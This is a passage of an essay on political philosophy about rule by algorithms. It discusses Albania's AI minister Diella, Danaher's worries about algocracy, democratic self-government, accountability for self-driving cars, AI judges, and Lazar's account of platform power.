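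If only a few people can switch the algocrat off, it brings back the inequality it was supposed to remove. If citizens can switch it off by an equal vote, they still have a democracy, though one that delegates most of its decisions. Premise 3 is secure only if nobody can switch it off, and then later generations cannot correct its designers' mistakes. The equality argument is therefore stronger than Lechterman allows, unless people are willing to give up control of the machine permanently.

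Albania has an AI minister, at least in name. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would be minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would independently assess every bid for a public contract. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

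So far Diella has held its title without the power to award contracts. In 2026 Rama's government was only about to start building the new procurement system and said that people would keep making the decisions, according to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reported that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement in autumn of the following year. Diella's record therefore can't show whether a machine would award contracts better than officials do.

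Diella is more useful as an example of how a machine depends on the people who control it. A presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, Tirana Times reported. The state agency that built Diella also controls it. In December 2025 the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest, suspected of belonging to a group that manipulated public contracts, according to Tirana Times (2025). Koha's *Shqiperia krijoi Diellen per ta luftuar korrupsionin* reported that neither faced formal charges the following month. By August 2026 prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency of taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Even if the officials are innocent, a bidder who trusted Diella would also have to trust the people running it.

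### Danaher's earlier warning

The legal scholar John Danaher had already used the word "algocracy" for something much more ordinary. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, it means a system in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. Officials may still approve every decision. Danaher sets aside the familiar worry that such systems collect personal data in secret, and concentrates on whether anyone can understand them.

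His premises are that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He compares public decision-making to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space. The workers know roughly why the system is efficient, but they can't find anything without it.

A tax authority might similarly use an algorithm to choose whom to audit. Danaher thinks that to respect people as moral equals, the authority must let them examine and challenge the factors the algorithm uses, not just tell them that it identifies likely tax evaders. That is difficult when the law protects the code as a secret, when programmers can't fully interpret what a system has learned, or when many programs interact. Danaher also considers the reply that the programmers are really in charge. He answers that they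 may not understand the system either, and that rule by an expert elite would have its own legitimacy problem.

Danaher's argument adds to Lechterman's version of the egalitarian view the point that a ruler who ranks nobody above anybody else can still fail to treat people as equals, by coercing them for reasons they can't examine. An algocrat as clever as Lechterman's could perhaps explain its laws in terms everyone understood, but if it gave citizens a real part in making them, it would no longer be an algocrat.

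Danaher weighs this loss against the results a procedure produces, and he accepts that algorithms might catch more tax evaders or show less prejudice than officials do. So he doubts that it would be right to resist them in every case. He also considers ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging humans with machines, but doubts that any of them would be enough by itself.

### Laws that people did not make

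The third defence of democracy that Lechterman considers is an argument against premise 1. Some philosophers think democracy matters because it lets people see their society as something they have made. Someone who let a brilliant friend choose their job, home and partner might end up better off and still feel that the life wasn't theirs. In the same way, people might feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even if those laws were just.

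Lechterman thinks the algocrat would leave this interest unsatisfied, but he is unsure how much the interest matters. Many people might give it up in return for a dramatic reduction in injustice. He mentions a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But replacing some politicians is much less drastic than abolishing elections, and a low opinion of politicians could explain many of the answers.

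Democracy doesn't fully satisfy this interest either. A single voter in a large country almost never changes a law, and someone who is always on the losing side may feel that none of the laws are hers. But she can still campaign to change them, whereas under an algocrat she could only ask for them to be changed.

Someone in prison for a crime they didn't commit would have a good reason to accept the algocrat. But everyone in a country lives under the same laws, so people who were happy to give up their own say would be giving up other people's too. That makes the interest in having a say harder to trade away than Lechterman suggests, even if most people don't value it very highly.

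### Self-government as part of a good life

Ober and Tasioulas reject premise 1 for a different reason, which concerns what people do rather than how they feel about their laws. Following Aristotle, they think human beings are by nature rational and social animals who communicate, and that a good life consists largely in using those capacities. Citizens use all of them when they deliberate about the common good and decide what to do, "ruling and being ruled in turn". A machine can't do this for them, because the value lies in citizens using these capacities themselves.

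Ober and Tasioulas also argue that respecting citizens' rational ability means letting them govern themselves "without a boss". They think everyone eligible for citizenship has reached a threshold of this ability, even though some are cleverer or better informed than others. If they are right, the algocrat's superior intellect gives it no claim to rule. Their argument would also explain why a democratic decision can be legitimate even when a better one was available, which instrumentalists find hard to do.

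Ober and Tasioulas welcome AI as an "intelligent tool" but not as a fellow citizen. It could randomly select people for an advisory council, explain expert advice in language that suits each citizen, and measure support for rival proposals. They warn that elites could capture democracy if AI became the expert that made the important decisions, or if a few people monopolised the technology.

Their model is ancient Athens, without its slavery or its exclusion of women. A council of 500 citizens chosen by lot set the agenda for an assembly that met 40 times a year. Between 6,000 and 8,000 of the roughly 30,000 citizens attended each meeting, so even in Athens about three-quarters were absent.

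Many people today would probably stay away too. Tasioulas asks, in his Engelsberg Ideas essay, whether citizens with other commitments would want to deliberate seriously about politics. He answers that AI tools could make participation easier, but easier participation helps people who lack time or information more than people who lack interest. Ober and Tasioulas concede that AI cannot create the motivation for the civic education their democracy needs. If only enthusiasts took part, they would govern everyone else, which is close to Lechterman's complaint about direct democracy.

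An Aristotelian can reply that self-government is good for people whether they want it or not. Ober and Tasioulas reject the idea that a good life is simply one in which people get what they prefer. But liberals who think the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good would object to basing a constitution on the Aristotelian view. Ober and Tasioulas also believe that good lives take many forms and that people have to choose them freely. A nurse who spends her evenings playing in an orchestra already reasons, cooperates and communicates, and it would be odd to tell her that her life is going badly because she skips political meetings.

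Their argument therefore shows more convincingly that people should have the opportunity to govern than that everyone should use it. That still counts against the algocrat, which would take the opportunity away even from people who wanted it. A defender of algocracy might propose that people run their own schools, clubs and workplaces while the machine decides on taxes and defence. Ober and Tasioulas can't dismiss these as trivial forms of self-government, since they want more democracy at work. But they could reply that the algocrat would still make the laws governing every school and workplace, and could overrule their decisions.

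## Who answers for power exercised through algorithms?

Nobody has built an algocrat, but some judges already consult algorithms about bail, and platforms use them to choose what billions of people see. People harmed by these systems often want someone to answer for what happened. Eggert, Tasioulas and Lazar each give reasons that demand could remain even if the systems worked well.

### What accountability requires

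In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) defines accountability as a relation in which one agent accounts to another for some state of affairs, according to some standard. An employee accounts to her employer for her work by the standard set in her contract. A noisy neighbour accounts to the rest of the street for the noise by the standards of local law and ordinary decency.

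These examples involve two kinds of accountability that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes. *Forensic accountability* looks back at a harm and asks who caused it and who should take the blame or make amends. *Agent accountability* arises when one party delegates power to another and then checks how they use it. People who confuse the two argue about different things. The World Bank accounts very well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and its critics can both be right. The same could be true of a lending algorithm if a bank's directors received full reports on it while rejected applicants received nothing.

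An explanation is only part of accountability. Reddit once published the code of its content moderation algorithm, and prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Even if they had agreed, a user whose post disappeared would have learned why, but nobody would have had to defend the decision to her.

Legal liability is a separate concept, a duty imposed by law to pay compensation or accept punishment. A car maker's insurer might pay a victim at once without anyone justifying the car's design, and a neighbour may owe an apology for noise that breaks no law. *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, an article in Nature Machine Intelligence, makes the related point that giving an explanation and facing the consequences can occur separately.

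*Answerability* means that others can call on a decision-maker to justify a decision and take responsibility for it. Some philosophers think a machine can itself be accountable, because people can modify or delete it. Deleting a program might prevent another accident, but it does not provide answerability, because the victim still gets no reasons.

Lechterman traces gaps in accountability to several causes. Many people and programs contribute to one decision, the system's workings may be unintelligible, and people disagree about the standards it should meet. Better records can help with the first two but can't settle the disagreement, because accountability mainly means checking compliance with standards that people have already chosen. He points out that even officials who faithfully serve a genocidal regime are highly accountable in this sense.

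### Does a self-driving car wrong the person it kills?

Eggert has identified a problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the standard. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian who was entitled to cross the road. On the usual view, her right not to be killed means that others have a duty not to kill her, and they violate the right by breaching the duty. But only someone who can understand a duty and act on it can have one, and a car can do neither. The car therefore breached no duty, which makes it hard to explain how it violated her right.

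If the company had ignored a known fault, the people behind the car would have wronged her. Eggert is more interested in cases where the machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the harm to a human failing. In such a case, the engineers tested the car carefully and the owner maintained it, but it still did something fatal that none of them could have foreseen.

Eggert considers three answers. One is that the pedestrian had bad luck, as if lightning had struck her. Eggert objects that this takes the victim's rights too lightly, since harming someone who has a right not to be harmed should have serious moral consequences, such as a claim to compensation. This is closer to a statement of the intuition than an argument for it. But the cases do differ, because people decided to put the vehicle on the road.

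Another answer comes from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. That would give the pedestrian's family a stronger claim to compensation than bad luck does. But on this view, a falling boulder could violate rights too. Eggert doubts that anyone can reconcile Thomson's view with the idea that moral rules bind only responsible agents. Doing so would probably require a new category of agent, one that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

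Finally, engineers could build the car to act as though it had duties, giving way to pedestrians as if it knew they had rights. Eggert replies that complying with a duty involves knowing that one is bound and acting for that reason, so following a rulebook is not enough. She is right that imitation doesn't solve the puzzle about rights, but most pedestrians would still rather meet a car that reliably acts as if it cares than a drunk driver who does care.

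An authority that licenses a million human drivers knows that some of them will kill someone, but we don't usually say that it wrongs each of their victims. This counts against blaming the company for releasing the cars at all, even though it knows that some of them will kill someone.

The family can claim compensation even if no one is to blame. Eggert argues that people can owe it because they caused a harm or benefited from the activity behind it. Owners might also agree in advance to accept responsibility for what their cars do. But there may be no one who deserves punishment or can make amends for their own wrongdoing.

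Eggert thinks this loss matters but has to be weighed against the lives at stake. Lechterman cites 36,000 deaths a year from car accidents in the United States. If self-driving cars cut that to 12,000, insisting on human drivers so that someone could answer for each death would mean 24,000 more deaths a year. Eggert says that preferring more harm for the sake of accountability would seem "fetishistic". But she also notes that some of the people killed by self-driving cars would have survived among human drivers.

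### A right to a human decision

Eggert is more reluctant to delegate decisions that need moral judgement, which she thinks require someone who can notice what is morally important, reason about it, and care about getting it right. This requirement might be decisive in sentencing a criminal, but it is irrelevant to sorting recycling. She was writing about AI built for narrow tasks, but language models can now discuss unfamiliar moral problems in detail. Caring has therefore become the hardest part of the requirement for a machine to meet.

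This leads towards a proposed *right to a human decision*, which would entitle people to have a person make certain decisions about them, even where a machine would decide as well or better. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with the fellowship programme that supports her work, Eggert distinguishes two ways to justify this right. It might have good effects, such as making officials accountable and letting people speak up for themselves. Or it might follow from what people are owed as persons, if another person with the relevant capacities should make certain decisions about them.

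A claimant appealing against the loss of a disability benefit could use either argument. She could use the first to ask for a human official, because a human will listen to her and correct mistakes. But that argument would favour a machine if it did both better. She could use the second to object even to that machine, but she would have to explain why this decision needs a person when calculating her bus fare doesn't.

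Eggert's published article on harm by machines gives some support to the second argument. She writes that members of a just society have a duty to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing, which is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. But in the article she does not specify which decisions this duty covers or develop a right to a human decision. How to justify such a right is one of the questions in her AI2050 project, "The Ethics of Delegating to AI".

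Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), goes further and defends the right for at least some high-stakes decisions. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save them, she thinks they deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life. She adds that people who hand over such decisions lose something too, because they stop exercising their own judgement and responsibility. She would let public deliberation set the limits of the right.

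A right differs from a ban because its holder can usually waive it. A defendant who feared a prejudiced judge might prefer the machine, and the argument about respect does not obviously require a court to refuse that request.

### Accurate rulings and the rule of law

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) asks whether replacing judges with AI could better serve the rule of law. He adopts a modest account of that ideal, which requires laws to be public, clear and stable, and officials to apply the laws they have announced. This account is the most favourable to AI, because a machine does not get tired or take bribes. Judges can also be inconsistent. In one American study of randomly allocated asylum applications, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

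The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. He thinks only the result matters. Tasioulas replies that people also have reason to care how decisions are made. He thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to reason about what to do, so courts should respect that capacity too.

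That requires explainability, which means giving the losing party legal reasons that they can understand and challenge. Those reasons must also be the ones that produced the ruling. Researchers found that an AI trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on whether there was snow in the picture, which might usually have given the right answer but is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. Another system predicts the results of American patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms, and it could be very accurate without applying any patent law. Language models can now write fluent legal opinions, which makes it harder to tell whether the stated reasons led to the ruling or were added afterwards.

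Tasioulas also values answerability. A human judge commits herself to the law and answers for her ruling in each case. The designers of an AI judge can answer for the system as a whole, but he considers this a more distant responsibility. Similarly, a law school may answer for how it trains judges without answering for each verdict they give.

His third value is reciprocity. Judges and citizens guide themselves by the same laws, and at a trial each side can recognise the other as someone who reasons about those laws. He compares this with Plato's description of two doctors. One discusses the illness with his free patients and seeks their consent, while the other hurries between slaves and prescribes treatments without explaining them. Even if the second doctor's treatments worked, his patients would have no say in them.

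### A court with a ten-year backlog

Tasioulas reports that Indian courts have a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazilian courts one of 100 million. A smaller court might have a backlog of 200,000 disputes over tenants' deposits. If its judges decided 20,000 a year and got 10% wrong, they would need ten years to clear it, even with no new cases, and would make 20,000 wrong rulings. An AI that got 5% wrong could finish within a month and make half as many mistakes.

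The human judges do better on Tasioulas's three values, but only for tenants whose cases reach them. A tenant in her ninth year of waiting has received no reasons and no hearing, and nobody has answered to her. Tasioulas's values are therefore grounds for objecting to the delay as well as to the machine.

The court could let the AI rule first and give the losing side a right to a human hearing. If a tenth of the cases went to a hearing, the judges would have one year's work instead of ten. This seems better than using only judges or only the AI, although people who are ill or short of time might not appeal against a wrong ruling. The AI could also repeat one bias in every case, as could a single AI facilitator used in every citizens' assembly.

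Prison sentences would be a harder case. A criminal court blames people as well as deciding what happens to them, and people can reasonably want that blame to come from someone who can take responsibility for it. Yet a defendant who spends years in jail awaiting trial might prefer a quick and accurate machine.

Tasioulas's conclusion allows for such differences. He thinks the loss of explainability, answerability and reciprocity should be weighed against accuracy and speed for each proposed use, and he does not claim that AI can never properly replace a judge. When critics object that real judges often fall short of these ideals, he answers that human judging at least makes it possible to achieve them, and so can be the focus of "a valuable form of hope", though that hope is not much use to the tenant in her ninth year.

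### A judge's reply

In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal broadly agrees with Tasioulas and worries that AI will enter judging gradually, through "technology creep". Courts find AI easier to accept when they describe it as support. In Brazil, the VICTOR system helps filter appeals to the Supreme Federal Court. In China, the Phoenix platform drafts judgments for judges to review and sign, and an April 2025 press report said it had been used in over 15,000 cases.

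A judge who signs whatever an AI drafts is answerable in name only. Judges in the deposit court could end up in this position if they heard 20,000 appeals with the AI's ruling in front of them and little time to question it.

Stern also points out that juries give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. The public accepts juries anyway, so she suggests that the real difficulty with AI may be the absence of a human and moral framework. Her example is a good objection to treating explanation as a strict requirement. It is a weaker objection to Tasioulas's preference for human judges, because jurors are human too, and he values juries for letting ordinary citizens share in judging.

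Her last point is that governments and companies could influence an AI through its design and training, even though it might look more independent than judges under government pressure. Judges would probably not understand the AI well enough to notice. Litigants would then have the same problem as bidders who have to trust the people running Albania's Diella.

### Who may govern a platform?

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) examines a kind of power that is easier to miss than a court's power over a litigant. The essay grew out of a lecture Lazar gave in 2023, the year he visited Oxford.

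Political philosophers usually think about power in terms of laws, which forbid certain actions and leave people to choose whether to obey. Lazar compares this kind of power to the banks of a river, because it controls people from outside. He compares *intermediary power*, which works from within a relationship, to the bonds between the water's molecules. Two people who meet on a dating app can do only what the app allows, and without its matching algorithm they might never have met. In Meta's virtual world, Horizons, the software prevents groping by keeping users' avatars apart, so no user has to decide whether to obey a rule.

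Go-betweens have always had such power, but Iago in *Othello* has it over only a few people, while platforms have it over billions at once. Language and custom shape relationships just as widely, but nobody can rewrite them at will, whereas Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change Facebook's News Feed so that polarising posts spread less. Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because he thinks the strong would prey on the weak if nobody governed relations between users.

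Lazar asks what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. Good ends are not enough, because a ruler without limits could abandon them. Proper procedures limit the ruler by making him act consistently and letting people challenge his decisions. Even then, the ruler may lack the right to rule. Lazar calls this right "authority", though he notes that most political philosophers call it legitimacy. He thinks it must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures.

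He also applies this to AI companies. When a company trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, it is governing the chatbot's users. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its model Claude drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and the model had to work out how to balance the principles. Better principles would improve the ends, but they would not establish who had the right to choose those principles.

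Lazar argues that good rules are not enough if users have no say in them. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but argues that it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

Suppose a potter earns her living on an online marketplace with published rules and an independent appeals panel. The company decides to rank sellers by speed of delivery, and her sales collapse because her pots take three weeks to make. The company explains the change fully, and the panel gives her a fair hearing and confirms that the company applied the rule correctly. But she and the other sellers had no part in deciding whether speed should matter so much. Lechterman also recognises this limit, writing that on more demanding views of democracy, legitimacy requires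 political equality and collective self-determination as well as accountability.

Lazar argues that a seller's staying on the platform shows consent only if she has a reasonable alternative, and that "take it or leave it" is hardly how equals treat one another. Obeying laws made by elected governments is also a limited defence for the company. Lazar supports regulation, but many users live outside the countries that make those laws, and even those who can vote there may have little control over a platform that shapes much of their lives.

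Lazar accepts that the standards should depend on what people stand to lose, how much of their lives the power covers, and how few people control it. The owner of a small knitting forum can set sensible rules without holding an election, because members lose little by leaving, but good rules might not be enough for the marketplace.

It is much less clear who should vote on the marketplace's rules. Buyers, sellers and shopkeepers who compete with the site but never use it all have different interests. Lazar's essay gives no voting scheme, but he insists that people must also be able to resist those who govern them. People can break an unjust law in public and invite others to join them, but they cannot use a feature that the company has removed. Sellers would be stronger if they could organise somewhere the company could not shut down, though they would still need a way to change the rules.
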